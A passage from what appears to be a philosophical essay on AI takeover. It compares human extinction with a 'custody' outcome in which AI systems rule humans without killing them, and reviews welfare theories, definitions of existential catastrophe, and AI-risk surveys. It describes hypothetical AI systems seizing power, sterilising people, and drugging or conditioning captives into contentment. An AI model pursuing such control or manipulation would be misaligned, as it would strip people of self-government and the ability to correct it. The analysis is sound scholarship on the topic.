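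### Welfare as getting what one wants

On a preference-based account of welfare, a person's life goes better for them the more the world is as they want it to be. Suppose each of a person's wishes has a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and that an outcome satisfies each wish to a degree s between 0 and 1. The person's welfare in that outcome is then

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose a 50-year-old doctor could live either another 25 years after her daughter's death or another 20 years with her daughter alive and well. If only the doctor's years of life count, the first option is better. She would almost certainly choose the second, which is better for her on a preference-based account.

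A presentist can adopt this account and still count only the 8 billion people alive at the takeover. Later generations then matter indirectly, because people now alive want them to exist. A presentist who counts these wishes can therefore judge the takeover in which AI systems sterilise everyone but otherwise leave people alone to be a heavy loss to nearly everybody, although nobody dies early.

### Four kinds of wish

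The wishes that bear on a takeover fall roughly into four groups. The table assumes that everyone would live as long under custody as under human control.

| What a person wants | Extinction | Custody | Human-controlled future |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stay alive | unmet | met | met |
| Their children and friends to live | unmet | met | met |
| Humanity, its cultures and its projects to continue | unmet | partly met | met |
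| People to govern themselves | unmet | unmet | met |

Extinction scores 0 and the human-controlled future scores 1, so the recovered share equals custody's score. That score depends on the weights, which are invented here, and on how far custody satisfies the wish for humanity to continue.

| Weights in per cent (own life, loved ones, humanity, self-government) | Share if custody fully meets the wish for humanity | Share if it half meets it | Share if it does not meet it |
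|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 25, 10, 5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10, 15, 65, 10 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 5, 5, 10, 80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

People who mainly want to live and to see their families live should think custody nearly as good as human control, while those who care most about self-government should think it little better than extinction. If nine in ten people had the weights in the first row, one in ten had those in the last, and everyone's wishes counted equally, the average share in the middle column would be about 0.83.

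Custody can also come out worse than extinction. Some people want humans never to live under rulers they cannot remove, which is different from wanting humans to govern themselves. Extinction satisfies that wish, because it leaves nobody to be ruled. If the wish has weight w and custody meets all of a person's other wishes, extinction scores w, custody scores 1 − w, and the share is

(1 − 2w) ÷ (1 − w)

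The share is 0.89 at a weight of 0.1, zero at 0.5, and −3 at 0.8. Few people would probably give this wish more than half the total weight if their own children's lives were at stake.

### Why people care about those who come after them

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that nearly everyone relies on humanity's continuing more than they realise, so the third row of weights, with 65% on humanity's continuing, may not require an unusually public-spirited person. In *The Afterlife* (the title refers to the life of other people after one's own death), Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Few people would be indifferent to this, even though they would already be dead, and many would see less point in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for example, works towards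 a cure that may be decades away and whose value lies in helping many people over a long time.

The asteroid in Scheffler's scenario kills the friends and children who outlive us, which could explain most of our horror at it. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early in that world, yet James describes widespread apathy and despair, and Scheffler finds this plausible. He conjectures that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, perhaps including art, scholarship and good food, but that friendship and relief from severe pain would still matter to them.

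Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will die fairly soon, yet no government treats that as an emergency. In the infertile world the same deaths happen at the same times, and the only difference is that no new people arrive. If that would be a catastrophe, he argues, then in some respects the birth of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He considers the reply that people in the novel are merely disappointed because they grew up expecting humanity to last, but he doubts that a generation raised to know it was the last would feel much better. He also does not think fear of a lonely old age is the explanation, since robots that guaranteed everyone's care would not make people calm about the end of humanity.

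All of this rests on guesses about how people would react. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023) points out that people seem, judging by their behaviour, to care much less about future generations than about present ones. *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) is about how people ought to react, and argues that enough other meaningful projects could make up for the loss, so nobody's life need be worse overall. Scheffler allows that some of the despair might be a mistake. If a historian lost interest in Bulgarian military history because humanity was ending, the research might still be as valuable as before. But Scheffler is tempted to think that its value does depend on there being later people.

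That last point matters for a takeover that kills everyone without warning, since the victims never have time to despair. The point is close to McMahan's view that death is worse when it makes a person's earlier efforts pointless.

### Whether a powerless humanity is enough

Neither of Scheffler's scenarios leaves people alive but powerless, though the first can be adapted to do so. In the adapted version, AI systems take over thirty days after your death, spare everyone, and look after them and their descendants for a billion years.

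Under AI control, a novelist would still have readers, and grandparents could expect their languages and recipes to survive. A cancer researcher could still hope that patients would be cured, although AI systems would probably find the cure first. (Advanced AI might make human researchers redundant even if humans stayed in control.) But a woman who had spent her life campaigning for democracy would know that her work would fail completely, even though the people she did it for would survive.

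Some traditions could survive AI control better than others. Scheffler says people who take part in a tradition can think of themselves as "custodians" of values that later generations will hold. Under AI control, the systems would decide whether those values were passed on. They might let a religion or a style of music continue for as long as people enjoyed it, but a tradition of self-government could survive only in matters that did not affect the systems' goals.

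Definitions of what people want for future generations don't settle whether a comfortable life under AI control would satisfy them. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) describes a wish for the generations to continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". The IEET, a technology think tank, defines the collective afterlife as human-like beings living on in conditions roughly equivalent to ours. A comfortable life under AI control would meet both descriptions if health, friendship and learning are enough, but not if self-government is essential.

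Greaves, reviewing the 2018 book, sorts Scheffler's reasons into four kinds, and custody does better on some than on others:

- Reasons of interest come from the way present activities depend for their value on later people. Custody provides those people.
- Reasons of valuation come from things like songs, jokes and family celebrations, which would end with humanity. Custody could preserve nearly all of them.
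- Reasons of love come from caring about humanity as one cares about a person. A mother whose son faces comfortable imprisonment for life is glad that he is alive, but she would not say that he has what she wanted for him.
- Reasons of reciprocity come from the mutual dependence of generations. Later people need the present generation to leave them a decent world, but in custody the AI systems could cancel anything it left.

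Custody therefore seems to satisfy well over half of what Scheffler describes, as long as the AI systems leave human cultures alone. It would satisfy less if they gradually replaced people's values. Scheffler thinks most of us hope later generations will share our most important values, but that human survival matters to us beyond that hope.

He also considers a new species of nonhuman persons appearing as humans die out, and thinks their existence might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. An AI civilisation trained on human writing might offer that consolation, and extinction would then partly satisfy the third group of wishes. If extinction satisfied a fifth of those wishes, the share for someone who gives humanity 65% of the weight would fall from 0.58 to about 0.51.

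### Desires that give a reason to go on living

The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished between desires that are conditional on being alive and desires that are not, which he called categorical. A woman who expects to be alive next winter wants to be warm then, but that desire gives her no reason to make sure she lives until winter. Her desire to finish a symphony or see her son grow up does give her a reason to stay alive.

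Comfortable custody satisfies conditional desires almost perfectly, but categorical desires less reliably. The composer can finish her symphony, while a politician who only wanted to live to reform the constitution may find that nothing he wanted to live for is still possible. Counting his forty remaining years would overstate what custody offers him. Most people's categorical desires concern their families, friends and work, so they would keep more of their reasons to live than he would.

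Williams also argued that an endless life would become unbearably tedious once a person's categorical desires ran out. If that happened after 300 years and later years added nothing, forty years in custody would be worth 13% of a very long life under human control, rather than the earlier 2.9%. People who could renew their interests would avoid this tedium, and there seems to be no reason to think that everyone's interests would run out.

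### Wishes about events after death

No one now alive will experience most of humanity's future. Present people's wishes about it can count toward their welfare only if something can be good for a person who never learns of it. Scheffler's examples show that people care about what happens after they die, but not that those events make their lives go better or worse.

In an example from Parfit, someone meets a stranger who has a disease, strongly wants her to recover, and then forgets about her. Years later the stranger recovers. This satisfies a strong wish, but it is hard to believe that it makes the sympathetic person's life go better. One solution is to count only wishes about a person's own life. The cancer researcher's wish that her work will save people would then count, because it concerns how her own efforts turn out, but a bystander's wish that humanity will flourish would not.

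Greaves finds it "somewhat grotesque" to protect quadrillions of future people on the grounds that their existence makes one's own life more valuable. She also doubts that their existence does make our lives better. Given that there will be later generations, people may live better by responding to them, but it doesn't follow that people live better because later generations exist. Scheffler rejects the self-interested reading, saying that we have an interest in later people partly because they already matter to us. That reply seems right about motivation, but it leaves unclear how much of the loss to count as a harm to present people.

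In the small variant, only one million people survive, which avoids 0.0125% of the loss if only life-years count. But all 8 billion people, including those who die, may have wanted humanity to continue. If that wish gets a quarter of the total weight and a thousand more years of humanity would satisfy a quarter of it, the small variant avoids at least 6% of the loss, about 500 times as much.

### Wants formed under AI control

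People adjust their wishes to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Someone might give self-government 40% of the weight at the takeover and each of the three other groups of wishes 20%. If custody half met her wish for humanity to continue, her share would be 0.50. If twenty years later she gave self-government only 5% and divided the rest equally among the other groups, her share would rise to 0.79, even though her circumstances had not improved.

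We cannot ignore every wish that people have adapted to their circumstances. Nearly everyone has adapted to being mortal, and we usually regard a person who has made peace with dying as wise. Deliberate manipulation is a stronger reason to discount a wish. AI systems able to run the world could presumably make people content through schooling, entertainment or drugs, and would have an obvious motive to do so. If people in custody said they were content, that would therefore be weak evidence that custody was good for them.

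Scheffler imagines people who have lost interest in their activities because humanity is ending. A powerful being offers either to restore humanity's future or to give everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe it has been restored. Hardly anyone would think the two offers equally good. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to be free would not think that losing this desire was as good as becoming free.

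For people who were already adults at the takeover, the wishes they had before it seem a better guide than those they formed under AI control. An exception might be a change of mind that a person would still endorse after learning exactly how it came about. Children born in custody have no earlier wishes to consult. Presentists don't count these children anyway, but anyone who does must either accept wishes that the AI systems shaped or use a standard other than what people want.

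### A future nobody expected

Few people today plan on humanity settling other stars. Most probably judge outcomes by comparing them with the present. By that standard, people under AI control would lose political power but may gain better medicine and an end to poverty. A citizen of a dictatorship might notice little change in day-to-day politics, but she would lose the hope that her country's politics could one day be different.

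If welfare means getting what one actually wants, this is not a bias. An empty galaxy is then a loss only to people who wanted it settled, and even their loss is limited. Someone who gives space settlement 10% of the weight loses at most 10% of the possible welfare when custody rules it out, whether settlement would have added a thousand lives or 10³⁰. This is largely why preference-based shares can be near a half while the total view's share is 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

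But a measure that depends on people's expectations can change even when the outcomes stay the same. If schools had taught everyone for a century that their descendants would live among the stars, people would feel the loss of that future far more. One common remedy is to ask what people would want if they were fully informed. Some would probably come to care about a vast future after thinking about it, and others would not. People who could expect to live for 1,400 years might even care less about posterity than people do now, if people value posterity partly because it makes the prospect of dying easier to bear.

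### Putting living people first

Barnett, who defended the possible value of an AI civilisation, also gives great weight to people now alive. He objects that if every potential future person counts, the billions who already exist count for almost nothing by comparison. He thinks extinction by AI would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, and that this would not be far worse than the gradual deaths from ageing that the same people already face. He distinguishes this concern from what he calls human species preservationism, the view that it would be worth delaying a cure for ageing by a century to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

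Barnett is largely comfortable with human disempowerment, with some caveats. He considers the goal of keeping humans in control an arbitrary preference for our own species, and thinks it more important that humans and AI systems have incentives to compromise peacefully. Someone with his priorities should rank a future where humans live comfortably under AI control close to one where humans stay in control.

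The charge of arbitrariness works against the claim that human rule is better in itself, but it is less convincing as a reason to discount what living people want. If it is good for a man to get the medical care he wants, the same account of welfare makes it good for him to get the vote he wants, and counting that wish requires no special regard for his species. Barnett could reply that people mostly want control as a means to safety and prosperity, which AIs that looked after them well would provide anyway. That may be true of many people, but it is hardly true of everyone who has sacrificed both to fight for independence.

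Bostrom's working paper on when to launch superintelligence measures welfare mainly by the length and quality of existing people's lives. Critics objected that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and want to live in a world they can understand. One critic predicted that any politician would call it "extremely catastrophic" if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Others replied that falling birth rates, and politics devoted almost entirely to the living, suggest people care less about future generations than the critics claimed. The critics answered that governments plan decades or centuries ahead for climate change and nuclear waste.

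Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. He already discusses care for relatives in his paper and concludes that its effects on timing may roughly cancel out, because old people might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people might want to hurry for their parents'. He notes that most people already can't explain their own devices or institutions, and he thinks AI could make the world easier to understand. He sets aside the wish for the world not to end, leaving it to a separate analysis of existential risk. He also says he would not endorse the paper's stance as the whole truth, and offers it as one part of a fuller view.

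The cancelling argument is reasonable for timing, but it doesn't apply to the choice between custody and extinction, because extinction kills both the grandchildren and the grandparents. An AI system that explained everything to people in custody would satisfy their wish to understand the world, but not a wish to have some say in it. Leaving out the wish for the world not to end is more serious, because existing people have that wish and it can completely change the paper's simplest result.

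That result puts the highest acceptable risk of extinction at about 97%. Suppose instead that half of everyone's welfare depends on humanity's survival and half on their own years of life. Without superintelligence, humanity survives and people get 40 of the possible 1,400 years, which scores about 0.51. A successful launch scores 1 and extinction scores 0, so the highest acceptable risk is about 49%. If humanity's survival accounts for 90% of welfare, the highest acceptable risk is just under 10%.

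## Existential catastrophe defined as lost potential

People who study the worst risks to humanity usually class both extinction and custody as existential catastrophes, meaning events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. Treating the two as similar disasters fits the total view, on which custody avoids almost none of the loss, but fits badly with views on which sparing 8 billion people avoids half of the loss or more. Using this category may therefore favour one theory of value without argument, depending on who belongs to "humanity" and how one measures "potential".

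### The definitions of Bostrom and Ord

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A "terminal" risk either kills its victims or leaves them with far less chance of ever living the life they aspire to. Examples are a life sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a whole people. An existential risk is terminal for all of humanity. Custody easily fits this definition because it resembles a worldwide life sentence, a reason that concerns what happens to people rather than how many of them there will be.

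Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, a far more capable successor to present-day humans. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, posthumanity gradually loses the things we value. Bostrom gives AI examples of both a bang and a shriek. In the bang, a superintelligence turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, a superintelligence takes over and pursues goals that its makers gave it by mistake. Custody is a crunch if we consider only the humans, and a shriek if we consider the whole civilisation that the AI systems run.

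In his 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote of potential "for desirable future development" and replaced the four classes:

- Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, which is close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible.
- Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that permanently yields only a small part of the possible value.
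- Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life from Earth, where "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. If only the captive humans counted, they would never reach technological maturity, so custody, in which humans survive under AI control, would be permanent stagnation, which Bostrom defines in purely descriptive terms. But AI systems able to run a civilisation also meet his definition of humanity. If they count, humanity has probably reached maturity, and custody can only be a flawed realisation. Putting it in that class requires a judgement about value, on which people can disagree. Bostrom expects general agreement that the outcome is flawed if a small population scrapes a miserable living in a wrecked ecosystem while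 powerful technology goes unused, but comfortable custody is a harder case.

A thriving AI civilisation that had killed every human would fall into none of the four classes. But if its machines lacked consciousness, Bostrom would call it a flawed realisation, because nobody would be there to enjoy its wealth and capabilities.

Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe more briefly in *The precipice*, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This can be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Custody is certainly locked in, but lives at a welfare of 60 are not terrible, and 10¹⁶ of them have little value only compared with the 10³⁰ lives of the human-controlled future.

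Ord's chapter on AI puts more weight on control. In the extract that Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), he writes that humans can choose their future while chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot, and that a misaligned system would have reason to take that choice away. One of his examples of how an attempted utopia could go terribly wrong is *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people so thoroughly that the people have nothing left to do. He would presumably count even a comfortable life under AI control as a catastrophe.

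Ord also intends "humanity" to include any new moral agents that humans create, because he wants to preserve the ability to respond to moral reasons. Suppose happy, inventive AI systems with no interest in morality replaced everyone. They would be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, so on his definition humanity would have survived, but a strict reading of Ord's definition implies that humanity would be gone.

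### Greaves's candidates

Greaves compares the possible definitions in her 2024 survey in *The Monist*. The table applies them to custody and to an AI successor that kills all humans but then has as much welfare as the human-controlled future would have had. It measures value by the total view and assumes that the AI systems in the custody case have no welfare.

| An existential catastrophe is | Custody | Thriving AI successor |
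|---|---|---|
| the extinction of the human species | no | yes |
| the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | no | no |
| the loss of a large fraction of the future's value | yes | no |
| the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value | yes, if humans had a real chance of keeping control | no |
| the loss of the best future that is still possible | only if escape is strictly impossible | no |
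| the loss of what humanity could achieve by acting as well as it can | depends on who counts as humanity | no |

Greaves rejects the first definition partly because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so what matters is whether it happens early. It also would not be a disaster if humans slowly evolved into another species. The second definition fixes both problems but leaves out disasters that humanity survives. One of her examples is climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support without bringing human extinction any closer. On the total view, custody is bad for much the same reason, because far fewer people live.

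The third definition measures a loss as a fraction of the value of humanity's future, which Greaves takes to be whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She suggests that a "large fraction" might mean 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. If the human-controlled future would otherwise have happened, the fraction lost under custody is one minus the recovered share. Custody therefore counts as an existential catastrophe if the recovered share is below 0.1 on the stricter threshold, or below 0.5 on the looser one.

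Under this definition, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on how it turns out. Helping someone across the road could be one if it changed who was born and so happened to lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had proposed using expected value instead. Greaves's preferred definition is a version of this, in which an existential catastrophe brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value.

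The expected value of the future before an event depends on which outcomes are still possible at that point. Suppose that AI systems have already taken over for good and are equally likely to kill everyone or to keep everyone in custody. If they choose custody, the expected value of the future doubles, even on the total view. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that raises expected value on this scale an existential eucatastrophe, the opposite of an existential catastrophe. In this example, the decision to spare people is a eucatastrophe that follows the catastrophe of the takeover.

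Greaves also distinguishes a catastrophe from its discovery. In a case she calls Secret lock-in, a dictatorship uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent, but the public, unaware of this, still hopes to overthrow it. If people found out, their expectations would collapse, though the disaster had happened when the dictators took power. She gets this result by asking what the discovery would cause, not what it would be evidence of. The same reasoning applies to people who learn decades after an AI takeover that they will never regain control.

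### What "potential" could mean

Most existing definitions of existential catastrophe refer to potential, which Greaves considers understanding in three ways. One is as the value of the best future that is still possible, but hardly any event makes a good future strictly impossible. In her example, a global dictatorship has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The takeover is clearly a catastrophe, even though the best possible future is as good as before. Similarly, on the total view, AI rule with a 1% chance of giving way to the human-controlled future would lose 99% of the value.

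Potential could also be the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves thinks this excludes cases that ought to count, such as a dictatorship, which is a catastrophe because the people in charge will not act well. She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value without that condition, which makes the two kinds of definition equivalent.

Custody makes the option Greaves rejects look better. If "humanity" includes the AI systems, her objection stands, because the best thing the systems could do would be to give control back. If it includes only humans, custody destroys their potential, because they cannot escape however well they act. On the total view, a free humanity that never leaves the Earth and has 10¹⁶ later lives at a welfare of 80 also loses practically all the value of the human-controlled future. Yet those people could still decide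 to settle other stars, so it is natural to say they have unused potential. Expected value would reflect this difference only if there were some chance that they would change their minds. A defender of Greaves's reading can reply that potential nobody will ever use is worth nothing.

### Extinction as the benchmark

Greaves's general approach is to use extinction as a benchmark. Any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, is an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone dies. She warns that this picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad. The expected-value version shows why. An event qualifies if

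expected value now − expected value given the event > α × (expected value now − expected value given immediate, painless extinction)

where α is the fraction that counts as large. If extinction would be an enormous loss, the right-hand side is enormous, and few events qualify. On a critical-level view with the level at 90, though, extinction ranks above the human-controlled future, so the right-hand side is negative. Making a cup of tea, which leaves the future's value unchanged, gives zero on the left. Zero is greater than a negative number, so making tea is an existential catastrophe. If extinction makes no difference to value, as an Epicurean who counts only existing people might hold, the right-hand side is zero and a stubbed toe qualifies.

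Greaves says that people with such views would need another benchmark, but does not say which one. They could still find the concept useful, because someone untroubled by extinction might think permanent tyranny is one of the worst things that could happen.

The formula still works under presentism, but different events qualify. Extinction now would take 320 billion years of life from the people alive today. If α is 0.5, any war that kills more than half of them is an existential catastrophe, even if the population recovers completely, provided the victims had an average number of years left to live. On the total view, Parfit's war that kills 99% of people falls far short of qualifying if the survivors recover.

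### Whether the definition assumes an impersonal view

In 2002 Bostrom called even the worst wars and epidemics "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though he acknowledged that they were tragic for the people they affected. In 2013 he adopted the total view's way of adding up lives as a simplifying assumption. By this measure, whether AI systems spare the 8 billion people alive at a takeover has practically no effect on whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe.

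Bostrom's "maxipok" rule for impersonal moral action has the same effect. It recommends maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If custody is an existential catastrophe, neither custody nor extinction is OK, so the rule gives no reason to turn an expected extinction into custody. Bostrom says maxipok is at best a rule of thumb, and that there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe.

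Bostrom's 2013 paper also sets a standard based on how people fare. An existential risk has to be "crushing" for nearly all future generations, which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in their quality of life. Comfortable custody may not meet this standard. Later lives in the shared case have a welfare of 60, compared with 80 under human control and an average of 40 so far. Bostrom treats this standard and the loss of potential as two descriptions of the same category, but a future with few, comfortable survivors can involve a loss of potential without being crushing.

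But "potential" can mean something other than total future welfare. The table uses the recovered shares calculated earlier and again assumes that the human-controlled future would otherwise have happened. Extinction loses all potential on each of these views.

| Measure of value | Fraction lost in custody | Qualifies at 50% | Qualifies at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | practically all | yes | yes |
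| Average view, human lives only | about 0.50 | borderline | no |
| Presentism, 40 years left either way | 0 | no | no |
| Presentism, 40 years in custody and 1,400 under human control | 0.97 | yes | yes |
| Existing people's wants, all four kinds weighted equally | 0.37 | no | no |
| Existing people's wants, 80% of the weight on self-government | 0.85 | yes | no |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that custody half satisfies the wish for humanity to continue. So a person-affecting view can also count custody as an existential catastrophe if it deprives existing people of very long lives or the freedom they care about most.

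The verdicts differ even more sharply when human control was never likely. Suppose extinction had a 60% chance, custody and the human-controlled future had 20% each, and people would live equally long in the last two. The presentist's expected value is then 40% of 320 billion years, or 128 billion. A takeover that spares everyone raises it to 320 billion, a gain large enough to count as an existential eucatastrophe. On the total view, the same takeover destroys nearly all the expected value.

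Bostrom noticed early on that the word "desirable" leaves this question open. In 2002 he considered defining it in terms of the people then alive. Under that definition, even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world in eighty years would be an existential disaster, because almost all of those people would have died before it happened, unless life extension or some way of preserving the dead became available. He called this a "profound axiological problem" and left it unresolved. In 2013 he argued that even a person-affecting view should consider the whole later course of civilisation, since minds running on computers could live as long as their resources lasted. This is a good argument if people now alive can expect such lives, but it is much weaker otherwise.

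He describes other reasons to avoid existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams sees humanity's future as a network of shared projects, including science, art, family life and the search for a more just society. Custody would end some of these projects and let others continue, so someone who holds this view could deeply regret custody but still rank it far above extinction. Bostrom accepts that moral theories differ over how bad existential catastrophes are, and adds that the definition does not require them to be bad.

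The definition is only partly neutral between theories of value. How long AI rule will last and whether any humans survive are factual questions. But the definition counts all intelligent life from Earth, which rules out special concern for humans. It also requires the loss to be permanent, which means measuring it against humanity's whole future, although an individual may care more about a single lifetime. If AI rule lasted 200 years and humans then regained control, there would be almost no loss on the total view, but everyone alive at the takeover would die under AI rule, assuming ordinary lifespans. Bostrom recognised this in 2002, when he wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would not be an existential disaster but could be a terminal one for many individuals. "Potential" is neutral until someone chooses how to measure it, and the usual measure, the sum of all future welfare,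 is impersonal.

### The word "existential"

Custody threatens nobody's existence, so some people object to calling it an existential catastrophe. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that the term conflates how well people will live with how many of them there will be. The term also applies to catastrophes that nobody alive would recognise, such as a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies. Arepo concludes that universal adoption of a theory of value that did not add up welfare would itself be an existential catastrophe. Arepo favours adding up welfare but thinks the terminology should not settle whether to do so.

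The example is a fair criticism of the impersonal reading, but the conclusion drawn from it goes too far. People who rejected adding up welfare might still settle space out of curiosity or ambition. If they stayed on Earth and their theory was correct, they would lose nothing that mattered.

Arepo would treat most permanent setbacks as premature extinction, because humanity would die out much sooner if confined to Earth than if it spread. By that standard, a billion years of survival under AI control would count as slow extinction. This classification may be adequate for someone who adds up welfare, but it hides the difference that matters most to the 8 billion people the AI systems could have killed.

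Greaves partly sympathizes with the complaint about the word. She thinks the wider category would ideally have a different name, but would still need a definition because people worry about permanent losses that leave survivors. She adds that the term does concern the existence of something, perhaps a flourishing future. The post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends saying "extinction" when that is what one means. But *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what could cause extinction, gives Bostrom's wider definition and then uses "existential risk" interchangeably with extinction risk.

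## What published AI risk estimates count as the bad outcome

People who work on AI often state a p(doom), their probability that AI leads to disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society, so two equal estimates can describe different events. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, said that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The same month, the research group AI Impacts published a survey in which the median AI researcher also gave 10%, but for extinction or permanent disempowerment, and with no deadline. Unlike Hinton's figure, the survey's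 can therefore include outcomes in which humans survive under AI control.

### The AI Impacts question

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) quotes the 2023 wording of the survey's general question about the worst outcomes, which asks how likely AI progress is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the event in the same terms and gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the newest edition, which researchers answered in December 2024. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten of those invited took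 part, and the researchers who ran the survey think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies.

The word "similarly" makes it hard to tell what these numbers cover. Suppose a researcher gives extinction a 3% chance and comfortable custody a 12% chance. If she takes "severe" to describe how much power people lose, she counts custody and answers 15%. If she takes it to mean "about as bad as extinction", her answer depends on her theory of value. On the total view, custody is about as bad as extinction, so she still answers 15%. If she is a presentist who expects people to live equally long with or without control, she thinks custody is much less bad and answers 3%. Respondents therefore had to decide for themselves how much better custody is than extinction, and readers can't tell from the answers what they decided. The rise in the median from 5% to 10% could reflect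 more worry about dying, more worry about losing control, or both.

Another question in the 2023 survey weakly suggests that some respondents don't consider disempowerment extremely bad. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance. Only 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes for humans, with extinction as the example. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, an online discussion of the results, a commenter suggested that such answers are consistent if some people think severe disempowerment is good, then noticed that the questions also had different time limits. Respondents would only have to think disempowerment less than extremely bad to produce the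 gap. But the gap is small, and it partly reflects differences between people, because each participant answered only two of the four questions.

Earlier surveys used other wordings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2019 survey in which researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, again with extinction as the example. In a 2022 survey, 36% of computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents would count comfortable human survival under AI control as such a catastrophe if they measured catastrophes by lost future lives, but not if they measured them by deaths.

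The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median of 10%, but thinks their answers probably reflect published estimates and their developers' choices.

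### Estimates that count only deaths

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) about human extinction, which its organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022 the median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Neither figure includes outcomes in which 5,000 or more people survive under AI control.

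A captive population of 4,000 would count as extinction. Counting it this way makes almost no difference on the total view or to a presentist, since 4,000 people are one in two million of those alive. It would matter on Grill's version of the average view, where even a population that small would avoid three quarters of the loss if it lasted a billion years.

Estimates of extinction can also differ over who counts as human. In Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths, people who consent to become uploads count as survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. If everyone became an upload by consent after a takeover, only the second definition would count that as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, which can occur "despite continued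 biological survival and material prosperity". They give no probabilities for either outcome.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked a broader question about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. (A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek describes the question.) A takeover that killed half of humanity and kept the rest in custody would count. An AI-designed pandemic that killed a billion people would also count, even if the survivors kept full control of their future. A takeover without deaths would not.

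Several AI researchers have recently given estimates that count only human extinction as the bad outcome. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at roughly 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. These estimates exclude outcomes in which humans survive under AI control, so each researcher's probability of humans permanently losing control could be much higher.

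### Takeover, death and a damaged future

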